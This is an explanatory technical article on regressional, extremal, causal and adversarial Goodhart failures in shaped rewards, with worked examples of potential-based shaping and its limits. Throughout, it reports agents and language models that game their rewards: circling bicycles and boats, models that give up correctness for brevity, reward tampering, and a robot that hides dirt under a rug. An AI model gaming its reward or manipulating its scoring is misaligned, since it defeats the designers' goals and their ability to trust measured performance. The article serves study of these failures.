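# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart failures in shaped rewards

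## What a shaping term is, and four ways it can mislead

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state it is in, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, along with a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training changes the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less in that sum. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. For a simulated bicycle, the state is its position and lean, and the actions are turns of the handlebars. For a large language model, the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt together with the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or a piece of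 one), and an episode as one whole response.

The task reward, R, defines the task itself, for example by giving 1 for reaching the destination and 0 for everything else. It is often sparse. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that must reach for an object, grasp it and place it, and earns nothing until the whole sequence succeeds. An untrained agent almost never succeeds by accident, so nearly every episode ends with a return of zero, and the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one action to another. Even after a success, it is hard to work out which earlier actions deserve the credit. The same difficulty arises in training language models, because the score for a mathematical solution typically arrives with the final answer, and the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially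 with the length of the reasoning.

Designers respond by adding a second reward for something that tends to accompany success and comes along more often. This auxiliary reward is the shaping term, F. With a weight λ to set its strength, the agent trains on

R + λF

while the designer, in Bahrpeyma's account, still judges its performance by R alone. A football-playing agent, to take an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), might earn a little for each contact with the ball, and might then learn to touch the ball and back away, over and over, instead of trying to win. In current language models, according to Yang and colleagues, shaping terms reward response length, adherence to a format, style, readability and progress from step to step. They add a warning that each such component gives the policy a new surface to exploit.

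The designer rewards contacts with the ball because they have been correlated with wins in the play seen so far, not because they are valuable in themselves. That makes F a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true goal, which is whatever the designer actually wants. R can be a proxy too (a program may pass every test its designer wrote and still be wrong), but with F the designer makes the substitution deliberately.

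### What the extra term can cost

Suppose for the moment that R is exactly right. There is then a simple limit on how much of it the shaping term can take away. Write J_R(π) for the expected return that a policy π earns in R, and J_F(π) for its expected return in F. Let π_R be the best policy for R alone and π_λ the best policy for R + λF. Since no policy beats π_λ on the sum,

J_R(π_λ) + λJ_F(π_λ) ≥ J_R(π_R) + λJ_F(π_R),

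and moving terms across gives

J_R(π_R) − J_R(π_λ) ≤ λ(J_F(π_λ) − J_F(π_R)).

The left side is the task return lost to shaping, which is at most λ times the extra F-return that the shaped policy collects over the task-optimal one. So a shaped optimum that collects no more F-return than the task-optimal policy loses no task return. If training stops at a policy whose sum is ε below the maximum, the bound grows by ε.

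The accumulated F-return is the quantity to watch, because small bonuses add up quickly. Suppose γ = 0.99, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal fifty steps away, and the episode ends there. To stop the agent from standing still, the designer adds a bonus of 0.02 for every step on which it keeps moving. An agent that goes straight to the goal earns about 0.79 in bonuses and 0.61 for the goal (the reward of 1, discounted over fifty steps), or 1.40 in all. An agent that roams forever earns 2.00. The optimal policy under the shaped reward therefore never reaches the goal, and the loss of 0.61 is well within the bound of 1.21. Roaming earns more than going to the goal whenever the bonus exceeds 0.01, one hundredth of the reward for the goal.

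A designer who cannot estimate the two F-returns can use a cruder upper bound on the loss. *IncentRL* (2026) gives one for a penalty weighted by λ. If the penalty is at most C_max per step, the loss is at most λC_max/(1 − γ), where 1/(1 − γ) is 100 in the example above. If every state has a single best action that beats the next best by more than this bound, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but a designer can rely on this guarantee only if they already know the gap between the actions. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026), on training language models to manage their memory, gives a version for episodes with a limited number of shaped steps. This version has no 1/(1 − γ) factor, and the bound shrinks as the designer lowers λ during training. The paper treats the bound as a worst case and favors measuring shaping's share of the total absolute reward, which fell to 1.8% late in training.

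In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on correctness plus an equal reward for brevity. In most runs, the sum rose while correctness collapsed. When asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a small model trained on correctness alone reasoned for 205 tokens and got it right. The same model trained on the sum gave the wrong answer in eight tokens.

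Their simplified account of the collapse provides a good check on the bound. On a given prompt, a model can aim for brevity or for correctness. With their illustrative numbers, aiming for brevity always earns the brevity reward and yields a correct answer 10% of the time, while aiming for correctness yields a correct answer 91% of the time and a brief one 10% of the time. The expected rewards are 1.10 and 1.01, so the model earns more by aiming for brevity. Doing so lowers its expected correctness by 0.81, which is within the bound of 0.90. If the brevity reward is multiplied by a weight λ, aiming for correctness earns more only while λ is below 0.9, the success rate they assume for attempts at a correct answer that are not also brief. On a harder problem where that rate is 0.1, λ must stay below 0.1. This may be part of the reason why, in the actual training runs, a lower weight delayed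 the collapse without preventing it, and a weight that was safe for a model of one size failed at another. A rule that rewards brevity only when the answer is correct worked better. On one model, the chance of at least one correct answer in four tries was 0.581 under that rule and 0.220 under the plain sum.

### Four mechanisms

The bound limits the damage in units of R. It doesn't cover the true goal or explain why F and that goal would diverge. The usual starting point for explaining the divergence is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The forum post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposed that the law covers at least four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave simple models of them. In the paper,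 a "regulator" cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and admits only states in which M exceeds some threshold. With shaped rewards, the designer is the regulator and F is the metric.

Regressional failure is the mildest of the four, and no designer can avoid it altogether. In this model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high M selects partly for a high G and partly for lucky noise, so G comes out lower than M. Garrabrant gives the example of height in basketball. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player in the game, who he says is 6 feet 3. In shaping, policies with a high F-return would likewise serve the goal better on average, but by less than their F-return suggests. One can test this by plotting the goal against F during training and checking whether the goal keeps rising, but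 more slowly than F.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made this test more rigorous. They trained language models against a learned proxy score and used a second, hidden model in place of human judges, which let them measure the "true" score throughout. They show that if the proxy differs from the true score only by well-behaved, independent noise, the true score must rise whenever the proxy does. A true score that rises and then falls as the proxy keeps rising indicates either some other mechanism or noise that is not well-behaved.

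For regressional failure, Garrabrant advises designers to keep choosing the option with the highest proxy value, to look for proxies that track the goal more closely, and to keep a second measure with independent errors for estimating the actual gain. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add in *Embedded Agency* that a designer who knows the distribution of the noise can correct for it. If the true values cluster around zero with a variance of 1, and the proxy always reads exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, then a reading of 11 almost certainly means a true value of 1. Designers seldom know the noise this well.

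Extremal failure happens when optimisation carries the agent outside the range of behaviour where the designer saw F and the goal go together, which is the range of the reference policy. Height, for example, usually helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled on a court. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two forms of this failure. In the first, model insufficiency, the designer has fitted too simple a relation, such as a straight line where the higher powers are negligible inside the observed range and dominate outside it. In the second, the relation itself changes, so that G equals M + x when M is at or below some value a, and M + y when M is above it. A wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit produces this kind of change.

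If that is the mechanism, the failure should vanish when training holds the policy near the reference policy. The common methods are to stop training early or to subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the reference policy. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, in that the true score at a given divergence was the same with or without it. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the broader complaint that KL penalties and early stopping cap the available gain without separating a policy that earned its reward from one that hacked it. A policy that barely moves will barely fail whatever the mechanism, so the test is informative mainly when the designer can also show that F tracks the goal inside the reference range. A small divergence also does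 not guarantee familiar behaviour, because a small, well-aimed change to a policy can substantially alter what it does.

One remedy is a quantiliser, described by Demski and Garrabrant, which draws actions at random from a distribution that the designer trusts and keeps only the top fraction f by proxy score. If the proxy's average error under the trusted distribution is below c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With an average error of 0.001 and a choice from the top 1%, the expected overestimate is at most 0.1. They leave open where the trusted distribution comes from and how to estimate c.

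A short person who notices that tall people are good at basketball might take up basketball in order to grow. Causal failure has this form. The proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways for it to happen:

- Someone acts on a shared cause of the two, as when a teacher drills general test-taking skills and the scores on two tests, which used to predict each other, do so less well afterwards.
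- Someone sets an intermediate variable between the goal and the metric, and the metric moves while the goal stays put.
- Someone sets the metric directly, as when the teacher simply changes the grades. They call this metric manipulation.

In shaping, causal failure means that the agent raises F by means that do not also advance the goal. Garrabrant notes that this failure disappears when an observer only samples cases with a high proxy value and does not intervene to raise it. The designer can use this as a test by collecting many episodes from the reference policy, keeping those in which F happened to be high, and checking how well they did on the goal. If they did well, and a policy trained to reach the same F does badly, the failure is causal. The comparison requires similar values of F in both sets of episodes. Picking the best of a very large number of samples also produces extremes.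 Garrabrant gives a small mathematical example with two correlated quantities inside a hard outer boundary, where after enough draws the boundary determines which sample is picked and the correlation stops mattering. If the trained policy reaches values of F that no sample reaches, the comparison is impossible, and the causal and extremal explanations are hard to tell apart.

In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example and expected such errors to be easy to avoid. Reinforcement learning fits that expectation poorly, because an agent trained on F brings F about through its own actions rather than choosing among finished outcomes. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Long answers may be better because informative ones tend to be long, but padding an answer adds length without information. They expected causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their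 results. If so, the two can be told apart only by comparing sampled and trained behaviour, not from curves of score against training.

Adversarial failure needs a second party. On Garrabrant's account, optimising a proxy gives anyone with a different goal a reason to tie that goal to the proxy. Aspiring professional basketball players, for example, might lie about their height. In one version modelled by Manheim and Garrabrant, the regulator selects on M = G + X, where X is some irrelevant quantity. The agent knows this and first picks out states in which the product of X and the agent's own goal is high. When the regulator then selects for high M, the selection favours high X, which goes with a high value of the agent's goal in the remaining states, so the regulator's choice advances that goal.

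Calling a shaping term's failure adversarial means claiming that the agent acts on the scoring process because someone is scoring it. If so, the failure should depend on the agent taking account of how the designer scores it. A designer can test this by changing only what the agent has been able to learn about the scoring and seeing whether its behaviour changes. There are few remedies. Garrabrant suggests keeping the proxy secret, though he does not expect this to work against a very capable adversary. Otherwise, he suggests choosing a proxy so simple that adversaries have little room to add anything, but he says this is not a good plan.

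Demski and Garrabrant think the four types tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A shaping term that passes its tests under light training may therefore still fail under heavier training.

### When is a failure adversarial?

The definitions above hide an ambiguity that affects every label. Besides the scheming agent just described, Manheim and Garrabrant place under "adversarial" a second family of cases, in which the regulator uses incentives. They call these cobra effects, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Their formula for an incentive is

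agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric.

If R is the old goal and λF is the metric, the definition of a cobra effect describes the training objective of every shaped agent. The agent's behavior then counts as a cobra effect whether the failure is causal (the agent finds and changes some cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked), regressional or extremal. Under this definition, a simulated bicycle that rides in circles to collect progress bonuses and a football agent that keeps tapping the ball are both adversaries. The label covers nearly every case, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

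Gao and colleagues use "adversarial" more narrowly. For them, adversarial failure occurs when the policy "actively manipulates the proxy", and they did not expect to see any because they judged the models of 2022 too weak to do it. Demski and Garrabrant also write of agents that manipulate the proxy intelligently. This definition is still too broad, because manipulating a metric is already a causal failure. An agent can stumble on a way of setting a measurement directly, and training can reinforce it. The agent need not represent that the number is a score or that someone will act on it. From here on, "adversarial" means that the agent acts on the scoring process because someone is scoring it. If an agent merely finds an easy way to raise F, the failure is causal or extremal, even if the result looks cunning.

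The narrow sense is harder to apply because it requires facts about the agent, which are harder to establish than a falling score. Whether a proxy tracks the goal is a fact about the proxy, and *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) contains the view that the whole gap is a property of the proxy and does not depend on the optimiser's intent. The same work nevertheless credits the taxonomy with separating benign drift from optimisation aimed at the gap, a distinction that depends on facts about the agent. The broad sense avoids this difficulty but loses the distinction.

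### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an early reply on the same forum, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use, and that the scheme defines some types in statistical terms but adversarial failure in terms of agents. With such different kinds of definition, nobody can show that the types exclude one another or exhaust the possibilities. Manheim answered in the comments that the paper had itself marked the adversarial type as less clear than the rest. He added that, in later work on cases with several agents, he had concluded that all such failures are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This concedes a good deal of the objection, because "adversarial" then explains why a proxy failed, while the other labels describe how it failed, and a single failure can carry two labels.

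The other main objection is that regressional failure hardly counts as a case of Goodhart's law. Under that law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If height predicts skill imperfectly, and seven-footers are still better on average than shorter players, then height remains the decent, imperfect measure it was before anyone selected on it. Regressional failure, the first of Manheim and Garrabrant's types, therefore fits poorly with their own definition, which requires optimisation to make the statistical relationship collapse.

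This seems right as a point about words, but the type is still worth keeping for a practical reason: it supplies the baseline. Noise alone guarantees some shortfall between F and the goal, and a designer who has no estimate of that shortfall cannot tell whether a disappointing result needs further explanation. The critic also grants that the size of the shortfall at the extremes can surprise people, even when the correlation is high.

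The same reply mentions, almost in passing, a gap in the scheme that matters more for shaping. All four types concern what happens as the proxy increases, but a reward can have its maximum in the right place and still slope the wrong way where the agent starts. The example is an agent learning to cross a room, in an episode that ends without penalty if the agent walks out of bounds. Penalties were plentiful and positive reward was hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave at once and collect zero. In the loss bound, this failure belongs to ε, the distance between the policy that training found and the best policy for the reward it had, and none of the four tests will detect it.

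### Krakovna and Kumar's alternative

Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort failures by the stage at which they enter the design. The stages are the ideal specification, which perfectly describes what the designer wants; the best approximation to it that the chosen formalism allows; the reward that the designer actually wrote down; and the running code. The gap between the ideal and the best approximation is regressional. The gap between that approximation and the written reward is extremal, and includes both reward gaming and side effects, such as a broken vase that the reward has no term for. The gap between the written reward and the running code is causal, and includes tampering, in which the agent changes the machinery that computes its reward. In the toy environment Rocks & Diamonds, for example, the agent can alter the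 reward function to reward rocks, and so receive more reward without delivering more diamonds. Adversarial failure can enter at any stage, since an adversary can exploit any gap. Krakovna and Kumar are unsure that they have drawn the line between regressional and extremal failure in the right place, because a badly chosen formalism could also go wrong in systematic, extremal ways.

The scheme shows a designer where to look, but it limits the causal type to tampering and so classifies many shaping failures differently from the sampling test. Krakovna and Kumar discuss a boat-racing game in which the agent goes in circles, repeatedly hitting the same reward blocks. They class this as extremal, a change of regime, because ordinary racing never reaches such scores. Under the sampling test it is causal, because the ordinary races with more blocks hit were presumably the better ones, and the agent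 raised its count in a way that bypasses racing. Manheim and Garrabrant allow that the types often occur together, and the boat may well be both. Treating the failure as extremal leads to keeping the boat's driving close to that of ordinary racers, while treating it as causal leads to rewarding each block only once.

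## A bicycle that rode in circles: progress bonuses and potential-based shaping

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known failure of a shaping term. An agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function."

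When the goal is far away, a bicycle riding in a circle heads towards it for about half of each lap and away from it for the other half. The agent received a bonus during the first half and no penalty during the second. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, says the bonus was for keeping balance, and that the agent circled because turning towards the goal risked a fall. But the two experimenters themselves described a bonus for heading towards the goal.

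Suppose an agent is on a straight road, ten steps from a goal, with γ = 0.99. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a bonus of 0.1 for every step towards it. If it rides straight there, its ten bonuses are worth 0.96 after discounting, and the goal reward is worth 0.91 because it comes on the tenth step, after nine rounds of discounting. The total return is about 1.87. If it instead steps forward and back forever, it collects a bonus on every second step, for a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 5.03. Riding to within one step of the goal and shuttling there raises the return to 5.41. This strategy has a higher return than reaching the goal whenever the bonus exceeds about 0.021, roughly a fiftieth of the goal reward.

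Discounting at least limits the total reward an agent can collect from the loop, but Klassen's version of the problem has no discounting. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, each move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. One step forward and one back therefore give a net reward of 1. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, so a designer cannot fix the problem by raising the reward for reaching the goal.

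The football agent from the previous section, which Parr says "vibrates" against the ball, fails in the same way, though it doesn't circle. A designer could look for a touch reward small enough to be safe, but Parr notes that such rewards are hard to balance. The threshold of 0.021, for example, depends on the discount factor and the size of the goal reward, so the designer has to recalculate it for every task.

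OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives more detail on the boat race that Krakovna and Kumar classed as extremal. Players of the game, CoastRunners, are supposed to finish the race quickly, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it arrived just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than a boat can by completing the course normally.

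*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That fairly describes their role in the game's design, but in OpenAI's account the score was the boat's whole reward, and nothing in it rewarded finishing. Unlike the bicycle, the boat therefore had an F but no R, which limits what any repair of F could have achieved.

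### Potential-based shaping

An obvious repair for the bicycle is to charge the agent for riding away as much as it earns for riding back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s', it receives the discounted change in that score:

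F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

On the straight road, let Φ be −0.1 times the distance to the goal, so it rises from −1.0 at the start to 0 at the goal. The first step forward earns 0.99 × (−0.9) + 1.0, or 0.109. Stepping back earns 0.99 × (−1.0) + 0.9, or −0.09. The discounted shaping rewards add up to exactly 1.0 whether the agent goes straight to the goal or shuttles forever. The difference in their total discounted returns, 1.91 for the direct ride and 1.00 for the shuttle, therefore comes entirely from the goal reward.

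Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives the usual intuition that no cycle through the states yields a net benefit from the shaping. This is exactly true when γ is 1. In the discounted example, each lap leaves a small surplus of 0.0199 because the potentials are negative. But an agent that stands still for two steps at the start collects the same amount, so the surplus gives it no reason to ride in circles.

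That the two totals agree is no accident of the numbers. Take any episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), after one round of discounting. The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, the terms in Φ(s₂) cancel against the third step, and so on down the line, until only the two ends remain:

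total shaping = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then the first term shrinks to zero as N grows. If the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero, the first term is zero at once. In both cases

shaped return = task return − Φ(s₀).

The agent does not choose its starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. Subtracting it from every policy's return leaves their ranking unchanged, so the best policy under R + F is also the best policy under R, which proves the theorem. Multiplying F by a weight λ just replaces Φ with λΦ, so the result holds at any weight. In the loss bound of the previous section, the shaped policy's extra F-return becomes zero, and no task return is lost.

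Klassen remarks that potential-based shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, because a policy that falls short of the best by some amount under the shaped reward falls short by the same amount under R. The slides prove the theorem differently, using the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so the best action does not change.

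That proof also suggests which potential to choose. If Φ(s) equals the best return available from s, the shaped problem has a value of zero in every state, and the agent can find the right action by looking one step ahead. A designer who already knew those values would have little need for training, but a rough estimate may still help. Ng and colleagues tried this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, where each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds with probability 0.8. A step aimed at the goal makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress, so they set Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and also tried half that value. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. Rewards for subgoals can therefore be potential-based too, just like rewards for distance.

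### The converse

Ng and colleagues also proved that if F is not potential-based, there is some environment in which adding F makes the agent prefer a policy that is worse for the task.

Part of the reason is that a safe F can depend only on the states before and after a move. Suppose that two actions lead from the same state to the same next state, and F gives 0.3 more reward for the first. If R favours the second by 0.2 and nothing else differs, the shaped agent picks the wrong one. For the rest of the argument, Parr starts from the undiscounted case and the requirement that F add up to zero around every loop. If it does, the total between two states is the same by every route and can serve as the difference in potential. If some loop has a nonzero total, one can choose R so that the loop is only just worth avoiding, or only just worth taking, and F then reverses the agent's choice.

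The result guarantees only that a bonus that is not potential-based will lead to a suboptimal policy in some environment, which may not be the one the designer is working in. A progress bonus of 0.01 on the straight road is not potential-based, but the direct ride remains the best policy because 0.01 is below the threshold. Ng and colleagues allow for this when they say that other transformations may produce suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. A designer who uses a bonus that is not potential-based has to make those assumptions and check them.

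### Causal or extremal?

The bicycle fits two of the four types, one of which is extremal. If T is the number of steps towards the goal and A is the number of steps away from it, net progress is T − A, but the bonus counts only T. A competent rider seldom turns back, so A is close to zero and T is a good measure of progress. Endless loops lie far outside that range. T and A grow together without limit, and T no longer indicates progress. The extremal label fits because the bonus tracks progress well in ordinary riding, and because keeping the policy close to ordinary riding during training would have eliminated the loops.

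The sampling test supports the causal label. Among ordinary rides on the straight road that earned ten bonuses, nearly all have arrived or are close to arriving. An agent that shuttles back and forth has also earned ten bonuses after twenty steps, but it is back where it started, so it has raised the count without making net progress. The comparison is fair because the bonus count is the same in both cases and well within the ordinary range.

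Both tests are positive, but the harm begins with a single detour, whereas in a purely extremal failure the bonus would be a sound guide up to some boundary. An agent that takes one step forward and one step back, and then rides straight to the goal, earns 1.93, against 1.87 for the direct ride. A penalty for straying from ordinary riding would keep the detours few but leave the incentive to make them. Potential-based shaping removes that incentive by penalising A as well as rewarding T. This makes "causal" the more useful label for the bicycle, while "extremal" describes how far the unchecked behaviour went.

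The remaining two labels, regressional and adversarial, add nothing to the explanation. Regressional Goodhart depends on noise, and the bonus counts steps exactly. Adversarial Goodhart would require the agent to act on the scoring process because someone was scoring it, but the agent learned by Sarsa(λ), which estimates how much reward will follow each action and has no concept of a scorer.

The boat is a little harder to test, because its final scores are higher than any normal race can produce. The comparison still works early in an episode, when the boat has completed a few laps of the lagoon and has a middling score. Ordinary boats with that score are well down the course. OpenAI's first suggestion for avoiding such failures was to have the agent learn from human demonstrations. This treats the failure as extremal, because it would keep the agent near ordinary racing. A potential would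 not have been enough by itself, because if potential-based shaping is the entire reward, every policy has the same return and the agent has no reason to prefer one. The designer would first have had to add a reward for finishing.

### Where the episode stops

The proof needed the last term, γ^N Φ(s_N), to vanish. In practice, most training episodes are finite, ending when the agent reaches a final state or a time limit runs out, so the term may well be nonzero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000. The second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the first state, which has the lower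 unshaped reward.

An earlier proposal was to give no shaping reward on the final step. Grześ points out that this fails because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier, in the states just before the end. He instead sets the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops, even if that state has a different potential when an agent passes through it. The last step then cancels the shaping reward an agent gained by moving to a higher potential, or the penalty it received for moving to a lower one.

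The rule applies to time limits too. Suppose the designer of the straight road stops every episode after five steps. No agent can arrive, so all policies have a task return of zero. Under the distance potential, an agent that rides forward on every step gets 0.52 and one that stands still gets 0.05. With the final potential set to zero, both get 1.0. The correction restores the theorem's guarantee, but it also removes a preference for forward riding that the designer might have wanted. If the designer wants partial progress to count, the reward for it belongs in R.

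Grześ extends the point to several agents learning together. Shaping then aims to preserve the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. A non-zero potential at the end of an episode can create an equilibrium that the original game did not have.

### Learning that stops short

A theorem about which policies are optimal does not guarantee that the agent will find one of them. Wiewiora analyzed how potential-based shaping affects Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, of the return from each action in each state. If one learner receives potential-based shaping and another instead starts with Φ(s) added to each of its estimates for state s, the two make identical changes to their tables when given the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on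 differences between the estimates in a state, as it does in nearly all common methods.

Potential-based shaping is therefore equivalent to an initial guess. A good guess saves time. A bad guess doesn't change the best policy, but the agent may take very long to find it. Wiewiora cites results for tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal region as quickly as possible. If the initial estimates are too low, the time to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. It grows only polynomially if the estimates are optimistic and the environment is deterministic. Parr likewise warns that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, though the damage is limited because the best policy has not changed. But if the training budget is fixed, the designer gets whatever policy the agent has when training stops, which may not be the best one.

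The theorem does not cover the approximation errors that arise when neural networks replace tables, so experiments have to show how much of its result still holds. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. They kept a fixed set of baseline rewards, chiefly for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, and added three shaping terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetric legs. The robot earned these terms directly at every step in one condition, earned only the change in them in another, and had no shaping in a third. They compared the conditions on the baseline rewards alone, so that a large shaping term could not inflate a score.

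The potential-based version learned only slightly faster than the others, whereas earlier studies on grids and other simple systems had reported large speedups. Its results varied less between training runs, with a variance of 0.946 over ten runs, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline. The clearest difference appeared when Jeon and colleagues multiplied the weight of each term by factors from 0.1 to 10. Under direct shaping with high weights, the robot fitted its behaviour to the shaping term and did worse on the baseline rewards. The potential-based version changed far less, as expected from the theorem, which holds at any weight.

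The upright-torso term did the most harm at high weights. A running body leans and sways, so a robot that holds its torso rigidly upright runs badly. At its tuned weight, the same term was part of a reward that produced good running. This suggests an extremal failure, although the experiment was not designed to separate the types of Goodhart failure. Even at ordinary weights, direct shaping kept the robot's body closer to the target height. The robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with the direct term, close to the target, and at 0.639 metres with the potential-based term.

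One detail keeps this from being a clean test of the theorem. Jeon and colleagues found that training became unstable when they used the discount factor in the shaping term, so they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 elsewhere. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee. How much it gives up can be worked out by repeating the telescoping sum. In an endless episode, the shaping now adds up to

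−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)(Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …).

The second part is ordinary direct shaping at 1 − γ of its weight, which is one hundredth here. Even when the shaping weight was ten times its nominal value, the robot received direct shaping at only a tenth of the nominal weight, which probably explains why the violation did so little visible harm. Parr notes that practitioners sometimes skip the discount. The formula suggests that this is often safe when γ is close to 1 and the potentials are modest.

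### Rewards written by language models

Many designers still add plain bonuses, and some now have language models write them. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, a description of a task and had it write a reward function as a short program. A separate agent then trained on that reward. Most of the tasks were small grid worlds in which the agent had to, for example, find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The generated rewards were not potential-based, and Wang and colleagues state that such rewards are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

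The two common failures were "reward flooding", in which shaping reward piles up while the task remains undone, and misunderstanding the information the environment provides. On LavaGap, where agents must cross a small room without touching lava, agents trained on the model's first attempt succeeded 38.2% of the time, compared with 64.4% for agents trained without shaping. The spread between runs was wide, around 20 percentage points in both conditions, but the extra reward brought no benefit there.

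Wang and colleagues then let the model revise its program after short trial runs. An automatic check raised a warning whenever the average shaped reward was above 0.5 while the success rate was below 20%. This resembles the pattern of the circling bicycle, a high return with no arrivals. They call the check a heuristic, not a proof of reward hacking. With up to three revisions, success on a larger key-and-door task reached 97.6%, compared with 2.3% without shaping. On a task with a corridor, success rose from 31.2% on the first attempt to 86.7%.

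Their own control experiments cast doubt on whether the warnings caused the gain. A prompt that listed the typical failures in advance recovered much of it. When they gave the first attempt and the revisions the same guidance, none of the six differences, across three language models and two tasks, was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The check also misfired on running tasks where reward comes at every step and there is no clear success to count. A more robust option may be to have the model write a potential instead of a bonus and let the training code compute the differences in potential. Jeon and colleagues point out that this conversion is trivial for any reward that depends only on the state. It would prevent even a large shaping reward from changing the best policy, but a model that misunderstands the environment would still write an unhelpful potential.

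### When the task reward is wrong

So far we have assumed that R is correct. If R is itself a proxy, potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the proxy, even if that policy cheats. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example. A cleaning robot moves on a five-by-five grid with dirt in four cells. It can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The true goal is the number of deliveries to the bin, but the reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty, including covered ones.

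Osei added potential-based shaping to help the robot find any reward at all. The potential was based on the distance to the nearest dirt or, when the robot was carrying some, to the bin. Osei relies on the theorem to claim that the shaping could not introduce a new fault. Because episodes stop after 40 steps, that claim holds exactly only if the final potential is treated as zero. The trained robot reached a sensor score of 23 out of a possible 24, but it covered dirt twice and delivered none. The grid starts with 20 clean-looking cells, so covering two more should give a score of 22. One of the published figures must be slightly off, but the zero deliveries are not in doubt. The failure is causal, because covering a cell changes the sensor's reading without removing the dirt. The fault is in R, so no choice of potential can fix it.

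To stop the robot from covering dirt, Osei had to change which policy was best, which required an added term that was not potential-based. The revised reward subtracted 2 each time the robot covered dirt, and 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. The new policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, with the same sensor score of 23. The improvement cannot be attributed to the penalty alone, because the second robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. Both robots trained on a single fixed layout.

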